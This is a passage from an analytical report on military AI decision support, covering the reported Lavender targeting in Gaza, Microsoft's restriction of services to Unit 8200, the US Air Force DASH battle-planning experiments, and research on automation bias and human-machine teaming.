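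Accounts conflict on how far into the war the most cursory checks continued. One of +972's sources said the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, but others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. The Post's wider range of vetting times probably reflects different units, phases of the war and kinds of target. Nobody outside the IDF can tell how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

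### What an error rate of 10% implies

If Lavender marked 37,000 people and 10% of them were marked by mistake, it wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Gaza had 2.3 million residents, so that would be only about one in 600 of those who did not belong to an armed group. Even this low error rate would produce thousands of mistakes because the software scored almost the entire population, most of whom were civilians.

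The figure of 3,700 is much less certain than it looks, partly because the sample was small. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

A changing threshold could matter more. The sample was drawn from the names Lavender was producing at the time, while 37,000 was the peak. As a hypothetical example, suppose the list first had 20,000 names, of which 10% were wrong, and a lower threshold added 17,000 weaker matches, of which 30% were wrong. The longer list would contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. The army would therefore have needed a new sample each time it lowered the threshold.

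The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they shared the training team's loose definition, they would have counted a police officer as a correct identification. One source asked whether someone who had left Hamas, or who helped it without a salary, was an operative, and called the boundary vague.

The figure of 3,700 refers to errors in the list, not to people killed by mistake. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and some strikes hit a house when the suspect was out. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours, who could die even when Lavender had identified the suspect correctly. The limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect, so the permitted deaths around correctly identified men could far outnumber the errors in the list. The IDF denies that a kill list existed and rejects the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands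 of people in their homes.

### Was a check of 20 seconds lawful?

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to take feasible precautions, and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that checking only whether a target is male cannot satisfy the duty to distinguish, even if officers did so only occasionally. She also considers it unlawful for the army to have kept using the list without a safeguard if it knew that civilian men were on it.

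Her argument holds only if the same press reports are accurate, because it adds no new evidence about what happened. One of +972's sources gave the best defence of the practice, saying that an army has to accept the software's margin of error because there is no time in war to investigate every junior fighter. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

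People make errors too, and the law does not require perfect knowledge, but compliance depends partly on what further checking was feasible. About 300 soldiers reportedly kept the target centre running around the clock, which allows a rough estimate. If all of them had worked 12-hour shifts on nothing else, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 names in about ten days, or five hours on each in about seven weeks. They had other work, and some may not have been trained for this, so real checks would have been possible but would have slowed the bombing considerably.

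Andersin also examines facial recognition, which the Post's sources say soldiers used to match photographs of people in their homes with Lavender's records. A correct match identifies a person but does not establish whether he is still a member of an armed group, has surrendered or has been wounded. She recommends limiting the use of such tools where civilians are present and slowing down the decisions.

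The fixed limits on civilian deaths raise a separate problem, because the law requires commanders to weigh the civilian harm of each attack against that attack's military value. The IDF says its commanders assess each attack individually and never by category. If +972's sources are right, commanders applied the same limit to every junior suspect, and more accurate predictions of who belonged to Hamas would not have solved that problem.

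### Command policy or software?

Most of the reported harm can be traced to human orders. After 7 October the army decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be bombed at home, a policy previously limited to senior commanders. It also required less evidence, allowed more civilians to be killed, and used unguided bombs on junior suspects to save expensive ones. The Post's sources say analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, so the software let them question at least some results. But the analysts lacked the time to do so and, for junior suspects, were not required to.

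The Post dates Lavender to 2020, although +972 says the army developed it for this war. If the Post is right, the tool existed for years before officers began to treat its output as an order, and the change came from a decision about how to use it. Limits on civilian deaths also rose and fell within weeks.

The policy of bombing junior members at home depended on the software. Investigating one senior commander took a long time, and before the war Israel did not routinely track junior members. An order to bomb tens of thousands of them would have had little effect if analysts could have found only a few hundred. RUSI judged that the IDF's use of AI had been more about speed than accuracy. Officers also had less reason to examine each name closely, because they had thousands more if they rejected one. The loose definition of an operative was part of the training data, where a stricter commander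 might not have known to look for it.

The evidence suggests that policy was the main cause of the missing checks and that software made the scale of the strikes possible. Under the old rule of two human sources, the same list would have produced far fewer strikes. Without the list, the same orders might also have produced fewer strikes, or more bombing on even weaker evidence, but there is no way to test this.

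The case also complicates the idea that users should be able to adjust their tools quickly. A team that was short of targets lowered the threshold the same day. One officer told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision to have made at his level. Maven's soldiers used their freedom to switch off failing algorithms, in exercises where errors counted against the software, whereas the Israeli officers, by these accounts, used it to add targets because their superiors asked for more.

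### Microsoft withdraws some services

An outside company, Microsoft, placed one limit on Unit 8200. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and said its standard terms prohibited such use. On 25 September the company's president, Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

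Unit 8200 had built the Gospel and Lavender itself, and Microsoft did not switch them off. But according to Fortune, the Associated Press had found that the military used Microsoft's Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could then cross-check with its own targeting systems. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that officers had used the stored calls to prepare air strikes, as The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* recounts.

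Because Microsoft promises not to look at customers' content, its investigators used only the company's own records, such as accounts and emails. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not get. An earlier review had found no evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* says this was partly because the best-informed staff told the reviewers the least.

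By the time Microsoft restricted its access, Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the company's Dutch data centre, within days of the August report, and sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Guardian article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft also continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* complains that the company has not disclosed which services it stopped and which remain active.

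Microsoft finished the inquiry in June 2026 with its main findings unchanged. It promised to review contracts with security agencies more strictly before signing them and to provide an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The channel may help, since some Microsoft engineers had apparently known that the stored data included raw intelligence. But Microsoft still depends on someone reporting a problem, because it will not inspect the data itself.

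## The US Air Force's DASH experiments with AI planners

The US Air Force has published some figures on its own decision aids, whereas outsiders have had to judge Israel's targeting software mostly from the testimony of anonymous officers. The Air Force tests its aids in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each one, companies have about two weeks to write planning software while potential users sit nearby and criticise it. In the third experiment, 97% of the best program's plans were usable, compared with 48% of the plans people made without software. The Air Force, which organised the experiments and wants this kind of software, has released few of the details needed to interpret that gap.

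### Thirteen decisions in a battle manager's job

An air battle manager directs aircraft and other forces during a fight. When she gets a request to destroy a target, she has to find available forces that can do it, while more requests keep arriving by chat and over her headset. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Captain Steven Mohan, one of the participants, describes a harder request that needs two weapons on two aircraft, plus an intelligence aircraft and a data link. Bad weather or a risk to civilians can rule out a combination that otherwise looks good.

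In 2022 Colonel Jonathan Zall developed a model that divides command and control into 52 separate decisions and lists the information each one needs. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The 2025 experiments covered three that follow one another:

- **Perceive actionable entity** means deciding what the force could do about an object, such as strike, rescue or resupply it, and whether that is permissible and desirable.
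- **Match effectors** means choosing the best available weapon or other means of doing it.
- **Generate battle courses of action** means adding the supporting aircraft, routes and timing that the chosen weapon needs.

Splitting the job this way helps developers, because a company can write a tool for one well-described decision in a couple of weeks, and testers can check what it produces. The Air Force could also replace one tool without replacing the others. But Zall wanted the model to show how command and control should work in future, not just how battle managers think now. The cruiser officers in the Navy's research mostly acted on recognition, without working through separate stages. Later stages can also affect earlier ones, since a battle manager who finds that no tanker is free may decide that the target isn't worth striking.

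The first function includes deciding what is desirable, which takes judgement as well as prediction. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the model may help future leaders decide where to limit software for ethical reasons. Until leaders make those decisions, they are left to the developers.

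### Writing software beside its users

The experiments take place at an unclassified office in Las Vegas that belongs to the 805th Combat Training Squadron, the Air Force's battle laboratory for command and control. To apply, companies had to submit a proposal with a short military example showing that they understood the decision, according to HigherGov (2025).

Battle managers first run a simulated fight with the tools they use at home. This gives the Air Force a baseline and lets the developers see how battle managers work. The developers then write their software and test it in further simulations, which lasted 45 minutes in DASH 2. They often sit next to the battle managers and change the software based on their comments. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that developers asked about code names, chat messages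 and even what each member of the crew did. Mohan saw the tools improve from one trial to the next as the vendors learned to fit them into the crew's work.

| | DASH 1 | DASH 2 | DASH 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | April 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
| Decision | Perceive actionable entity | Match effectors | Generate battle courses of action |
| Teams writing software | Four companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team | Six companies, one Air Force team |
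| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Claim about speed | Decisions seven times faster | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute; people took about 19 |
| Claim about errors | Software about as accurate as people | Software about as accurate as people | Best software 97% viable; people 48% |

Battle managers influenced these prototypes faster than soldiers influenced Maven in its 90-day cycles. But the battle managers did not choose which decision to automate, and the Air Force's leaders will turn the results into requirements for future software purchases. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then the squadron's commander, said the aim was to prove that the process was better, not that one vendor was better than another.

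### Six thousand answers to 20 problems

For DASH 1, the Air Force reported that battle managers with software took a seventh of the time they had needed without it. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Henley (2025) explains in an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, that the crews worked without the tools first and then used them on similar scenarios, by which time they had had more practice. The Navy's TADMUS researchers avoided this problem by varying the order. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it may account for part of the gain.

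Accounts of DASH 2 differ on how much faster the software was than people. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That makes the software 120 times as fast overall, or 400 times as fast per plan. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) uses the figure of 400, while Ohlund gave a figure of 16. The Air Force has not explained why the figures differ, but they probably measure different things.

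Eight seconds is also too short for anyone to read ten plans. If a battle manager spends a minute on each of the top three, the job takes a little over three minutes instead of 16, which is still about five times as fast.

The number of options raises the same difficulty. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew taking the problems one at a time in that hour would have about three minutes for each, or about 0.6 seconds per option.

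Ohlund argues that a large set of options helps when the situation changes because if a tanker has to turn back, for example, the set may contain a plan that doesn't need it. But software that answers in ten seconds can make a new plan at that point, using current information. The thousands of options are more useful as candidates for the software to rank, which the DASH 2 tools did according to the commander's intent. A staff benefits if the top-ranked few are good, and the Air Force has not published how often they were.

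It did report that changing one algorithm would have raised the validity of one vendor's recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This is an estimate, as no results from running the corrected version have been published. The estimate also suggests that many of the errors had the same cause, which makes a long list of plans less reassuring. If each of ten plans had an independent 30% chance of failing, all ten would fail only about six times in a million, but plans that rely on the same mistaken assumption can easily fail together.

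### Weather, errors and "hallucinations"

The official release on DASH 2 described the software as about as accurate as people. Days later, Claude told reporters that some of its plans were not completely viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives Claude's example of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor even though cloud would interfere with it. Both statements can be true, because people's plans can fail just as often.

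Claude was describing an omission, although the outlet's headline used the word "hallucination", which usually means that an AI model has made something up. Finney told DefenseScoop that some experiments had produced inaccurate decisions because the Air Force had not given the software any weather variables. The organisers were therefore responsible for at least some of the errors. Claude also blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks.

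An omission like this is hard to notice because the rest of the plan looks sensible. A battle manager who knows the weapon may catch it. But the scenarios also included Army missile batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, and Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He valued the software because it suggested options he would not have considered, but he is also least able to check those options.

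After DASH 3, Ohlund said that his team had seen no hallucinations, but that does not establish whether the software had learned to deal with cloud. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation still could not fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Finney called weather a key focus of the experiment, while Ohlund said it was not a primary one.

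### Where the 97% and 48% came from

DASH 3 gave crews an hour to solve problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. Several of the experiment's conditions, which Ohlund explained in a Breaking Defense interview for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, gave the software an advantage.

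The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also put the operators under stress and used unclassified approximations of the systems and data the operators knew. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and tables beforehand, including how likely each missile was to defeat a given target, but people forgot or misremembered much of this under pressure.

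The company whose software scored 97% had prepared the same material much more thoroughly. Its developers had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. This was skilled human work, and the 19 minutes included nothing comparable for the operators. A well-organised, searchable table might have helped the operators too, much as the Navy's track display spared officers from remembering altitudes.

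Picking the highest-scoring program also inflates the score. If seven equally good programs each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being viable, the highest of the seven scores would average about 93% by luck alone. The Air Force can reasonably buy the best program, but it should test the winner again on new problems to see how much of its lead was luck. The comparison was also between one selected program and people of mixed experience, with no separate score for the best crew.

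The published accounts leave out who judged the plans, what made a plan viable, and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Experts can disagree about tactics, and a program's neatly laid-out plan may look better than one a tired crew typed in a hurry. The Air Force has not released the number of plans. A crew that needs 19 minutes per problem can finish only about three in an hour, so the human score may be based on a small sample.

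Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, even in a small sample. DASH 3 is reasonable evidence that good software with carefully prepared data can beat people at unfamiliar planning problems under time pressure. It is much weaker evidence that software can beat experienced crews at their usual tasks. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps.

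The figures also leave out the people working with the software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, called some of the results "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Her crew may have corrected the remaining faults or introduced new ones. DASH 1 measured how fast people worked with the software, and the final runs of DASH 2 compared teams using it with people working without it. But the Air Force has not published an error rate for these teams from any of the three experiments, and research in other fields gives reason not to assume that a team will do better than its best member.

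### Joining the tools together in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger version called MASH, which joined the three functions from 2025 into one sequence. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports that six companies and a military team took part, and that Space Force personnel worked as operators for the first time. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote software to pass data between the tools and gave operators a single interface. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that in each simulation, every function used a different company's tool.

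The organisers asked operators to look for weaknesses in the software's reasoning and report any they found to the developers sitting behind them. Captain Adam Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before, and could complete five or six in that time with the tool. By then his team also had another week's practice. In July 2026 Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way.

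When tools are used in sequence, their errors can compound. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time and nobody corrects the mistakes, the whole sequence is right about 91% of the time. With tools that are right 90% of the time, it falls to 73%. Thirteen steps at 97% each would give about 67%. These figures assume that errors are independent. Operators can do better by checking each result before it goes to the next tool, but checking uses some of the time the tools save.

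How far they will be able to do this depends on the role the Air Force gives them. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that a person "in the loop" helps to create the decision, while for a person "on the loop" the computer makes, sorts and sequences all the recommendations. The person has the final say in both roles, but a person on the loop has control over the decision only after the software has selected what they will consider.

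Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the laboratory measured runs with and without the vendors' software and showed the results to operators and developers as they worked. Specialists also analysed the operators' workload. The release gives no figures from the runs or the workload analysis, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a technical report on any of the experiments.

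### A fairer comparison

The Air Force already has the simulator, operators and software for a better test. That test would need at least four groups working on the same problems.

| Who makes the plan | What the group would add |
|---|---|
| A crew with its usual tools | A baseline |
| A crew with the cleaned-up data in searchable form, but no AI | How much of the gain comes from organising the data |
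| Software alone | How good its plans are before anyone checks them |
| A crew with the software | Whether people correct its errors, miss them or add new ones |

Developers would have to stop changing the software before the test and stay out of the room during it. Each crew would face new problems in a varied order, some within its normal training and some outside it. The organisers would hide faults in some problems, such as cloud over a target or an out-of-date fuel report, and count how often each group noticed them. Outside experts would score the plans, all presented in the same format, without knowing who had made them.

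They would score the plan each group chose and the total time spent preparing, reading and correcting it. They should also play the chosen plans out against a human opponent, because a plan can satisfy every rule about fuel, weapons and timing and still be easy for an enemy to predict.

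## What research on human-machine teaming has measured

Civilian researchers have often compared people using software with the software by itself, a comparison missing from the DASH results. Their participants include doctors, students and people paid to do short tasks online. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. There is much less research on soldiers, and most of it tests whether a person takes a machine's advice, not whether a headquarters makes better decisions.

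### When a pair beats its better member

Complementary performance, also called synergy, means that a person and a machine do better together than either does alone. Suppose an analyst labels 70% of images correctly on her own, a program labels 95% correctly, and the analyst labels 85% correctly when she uses the program. The program has helped her, but this is not synergy, because her army would make fewer mistakes by using the program alone.

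Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Because the tasks varied widely, they compared results using Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one. On this measure, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. The table compares people with AI to whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

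| Experiments | Gap (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The last two rows matter most for a military staff. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

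A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from, if the person's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated and the person chooses one of the two answers whenever they disagree. They would disagree on 36% of the birds, and to reach 90% overall, people must have picked the right answer in about 86% of those cases. They would disagree on 48% of the reviews, where an overall score of 69% means people picked the right answer in only about 60% of the disagreements. Always siding with the AI would have given the right answer in about 69% of them. People who were poor at judging reviews were also poor at recognising when the AI was wrong.

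If the same holds in a headquarters, an officer will be better at checking software in work she already does well than in work she barely knows. As AI improves, it will also outperform people at more tasks, and adding a person lowered the score on tasks where the AI was better.

These experiments do not settle whether to leave the person out, because they measured things like accuracy and quality, and an army also needs somebody who can be held responsible for a strike. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can also deal with situations that nobody designed the software for. Its example is the airline crew who relied as little as possible on the cockpit's decision aids when they landed on the Hudson River after geese had disabled both engines.

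In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how armed forces usually describe their tools. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better member alone, but with so few results the gain may be due to chance. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and all of them predate the language models that staffs now use. They are a good reason to measure a military team's performance rather than assume it, but they cannot be used to predict how well a particular tool will work.

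### Too much trust and too little

Trust is calibrated when a person relies on a tool about as much as its performance justifies. People show automation bias when they rely on a tool too much, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice despite evidence that the advice is more reliable than their own judgement.

Automation bias can lead an officer to act on a false alert (an error of commission) or to miss a launcher because the software raised no alert (an error of omission). A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

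Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten harder ones, in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and saw only part of the aircraft.

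In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in training. They chose at random whether each recommendation would be right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. They argue that complete beginners are wary of AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot use it about as much as they should.

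The curve supports the first part of that account better than the last. It includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so a low figure at the top could mean good judgement or stubbornness. Few people were at the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly. During practice, with no time limit and a clear view, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many were deciding whether to trust an algorithm on a task they could hardly do themselves.

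### What West Point cadets did with the same task

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. The main comparison covers the easier rounds in which the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer.

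| | Young members of the public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the AI | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice (automation bias) | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Rejected right advice (algorithm aversion) | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. But both groups were far more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

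The percentages understate how often participants rejected correct advice or followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all disagreements with the AI. If the AI was right in about half of those disagreements, the public and the cadets each rejected roughly nine out of ten of its corrections. On the same assumption, the public followed about 18% of its wrong recommendations and the cadets about 8%, close to what the researchers' statistical model estimates. Participants who rejected a correction may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of AI.

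Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, partly because they responded to how well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Cadets changed their answer 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been through extensive testing, and 4.6% when told it was still in training. The recommendations were right or wrong at random under either description, so the cadets' good habit of paying attention to testing led them to respond to a label unrelated to accuracy. An officer who trusts a vendor's claim of extensive testing is in the same position if the tests used terrain or weather different from what the officer faces.

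The comparison also can't show that West Point's training caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. Cadets are selected differently from other students, and 72% of them were men, against 43% of the public sample. The public took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets' low rate of automation bias is also based on only 20 cases. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias, and these results are encouraging for that policy but don't test it.

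Neither experiment measured errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice. Real software often shows its advice first. An analyst using Maven, for example, sees the marked objects first and may never look at the rest of the image.

### Who has taken part in the research

None of these participants were serving staff officers. The cadets were close to becoming lieutenants, but most were years away from the point where they might plan operations for a division. Horowitz and Kahn chose to study the general public, arguing that they had no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to respond differently. The later study counts against that assumption, because even cadets, who don't do the job yet, behaved differently from other young people.

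Paul Lushenko has surveyed people closer to those who would use these tools. He and Robert Sparrow asked US cadets about AI and future war. He also ran a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which participants judged invented cases whose features the researcher varied. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary, respondents trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the military should use and oversee it.

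Such survey answers are useful to anyone planning training, but they don't show what a tired officer will do with a recommendation. The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to believe that it was more accurate than people, so a survey that asked only whether they liked AI would have missed their caution.

The Navy's TADMUS tests and the Air Force's DASH experiments used experienced officers and battle managers, but mostly measured how quickly participants acted and how good their actions or plans were. The researchers didn't deliberately give them bad advice and count how many followed it, so the results provide little evidence about automation bias.

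The aircraft experiments also don't remove the need to test other tools. Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one type of military AI does not automatically apply to another, and the same is true of reassuring results. A person can look at a wing again in seconds, but an officer checking a proposed supply plan may need an hour and data they don't have.

### Patriot crews, the Vincennes and the default setting

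Two American air defence systems show how much the surrounding organisation affects trust. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three British and American aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. The software that tracked aircraft and told friend from enemy made errors, and the Army's established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings. Cohen and colleagues say the crews, for their part, failed to veto engagements that the machine had started.

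The other system is Aegis, aboard the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues treat the ship's 1988 shootdown of an airliner as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The evidence about altitude does not establish this, because a crew that misread the displays could have made the same mistake without deciding to distrust the machine.

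The default setting determines what happens when people hesitate. If a system fires unless somebody stops it, a confused, busy or slow crew allows the shot, whereas if it waits for approval, the same crew allows a possible attacker to come closer. The same tendency to trust the machine is therefore more dangerous to friendly aircraft under the first setting and to the ship or battery under the second.

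Commanders choose these defaults, and training one operator to be more sceptical does not change them. The reports of 20-second checks on Lavender's targets in Gaza raise the same problem. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (Layton, 2025) treats them as a case of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reporting and put more weight on the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Someone who approves a target quickly because orders require no more is following policy, and an experiment on individuals' biases would not detect that. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams, which could vary the orders as well as the AI's advice.

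### Explanations work better with feedback

One popular remedy for badly calibrated trust is to have the software explain its recommendations or give a confidence level. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reexamined the same research to find out why.

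Most participants in the 74 papers reviewed had little chance to learn. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. Where people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an estimated difference of −0.31. Where they received both, the estimate was +0.30, though the evidence for a real gain was weaker.

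A reader can't tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one until she learns how often each kind turns out to be right. Suppose software identifies a lorry as a launcher because of its length and its position near a wood. An analyst who later sees that half the vehicles identified this way were timber lorries will learn to discount the nearby wood. Without that feedback, the explanation only gives her another reason to agree with the software.

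The finding is tentative because the explanations-plus-feedback group contains only 24 of the 370 results, and none of the experiments tested feedback by giving it to some participants and withholding it from others. Studies that offered feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked several of these possible differences, and the direction of the result did not change. They call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

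This kind of feedback is easier to get in exercises than in war. In war, smoke may hide the result of a strike, a rejected target may never reappear, and nobody learns what would have happened under a different plan. The organisers of an exercise know which vehicles were decoys and can tell the staff the same afternoon. A force that wants its officers to trust software appropriately would benefit from recording each recommendation during an exercise and showing them afterwards which ones they should have refused.

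### Shared understanding and co-learning

Many researchers think a person and a machine need a shared understanding of the situation and of what each can do. In co-learning, both also adapt as they work together. The person learns where the software fails, and the software learns from the person's corrections.

The evidence that co-learning improves results is mixed. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) cites an experiment in which people and a robot practised urban search and rescue. Structured co-learning helped people understand the robot but did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

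Maathuis and Cools built a mathematical model of an officer and an AI assistant who spend an hour judging whether a planned strike would harm civilians excessively. The model tracks six quantities, among them trust, shared awareness of the situation and the authority given to the AI. The authority changes at this rate:

0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

The starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 give a rate of 0.18, so the AI gains authority. In the simulation this went well for about 30 minutes, but then trust collapsed, the AI abruptly lost its authority, and the expected military advantage fell below zero.

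The model shows how a team could become unstable if authority depends heavily on trust and trust can fall quickly. But no people took part, and the researchers chose the starting values and weights themselves. They also made military advantage depend partly on how much authority the AI has, so the drop in advantage follows from that assumption. Real officers who lost trust might check more carefully and still reach a good decision.

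Layton argues that AI handles measurable quantities best, so staffs that rely on it will drift towards wars of attrition, where they can count losses, and away from manoeuvres meant to shock an enemy commander. He suggests that Delta may have contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine in 2023, but calls this unprovable. Fortifications, mines and artillery are a simpler explanation. His argument is more convincing as a warning about what staffs choose to measure.

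### Command as distinct from control

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should have real influence over what a military machine does. It has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to test. A United Nations group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think in *Meaningful Human Command* that the emphasis on control is a mistake. In Australian military doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders. They argue that control suits machines that need close supervision, and that people will increasingly have to command machines that act with more freedom.

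Their model is mission command, the official command philosophy of NATO and many Western armies. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result she wants and the risks she will accept, and lets her subordinates decide how to achieve that result. With a decision-support system, she might specify which area the software may search, how many false alerts the staff can handle, and when an officer must switch it off. This would give her some control over the tool as well as over each decision, if the developers let her change those settings.

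The comparison with a human subordinate has limits. Mission command depends on mutual trust, and on subordinates who understand the purpose well enough to depart from a plan that no longer serves it. A captain who finds a school beside her target can recognise that her colonel would not want the strike, even if his orders never mentioned schools. Software may not recognise this unless somebody has anticipated the case or tested it thoroughly. Unlike software, the captain is also accountable for her choice.

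Hepworth and colleagues accept that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts. They illustrate their idea with an imagined operation, so it is still unknown whether commanders who state their intent to a machine get better results than those who approve its actions one at a time.

### The people between developers and users

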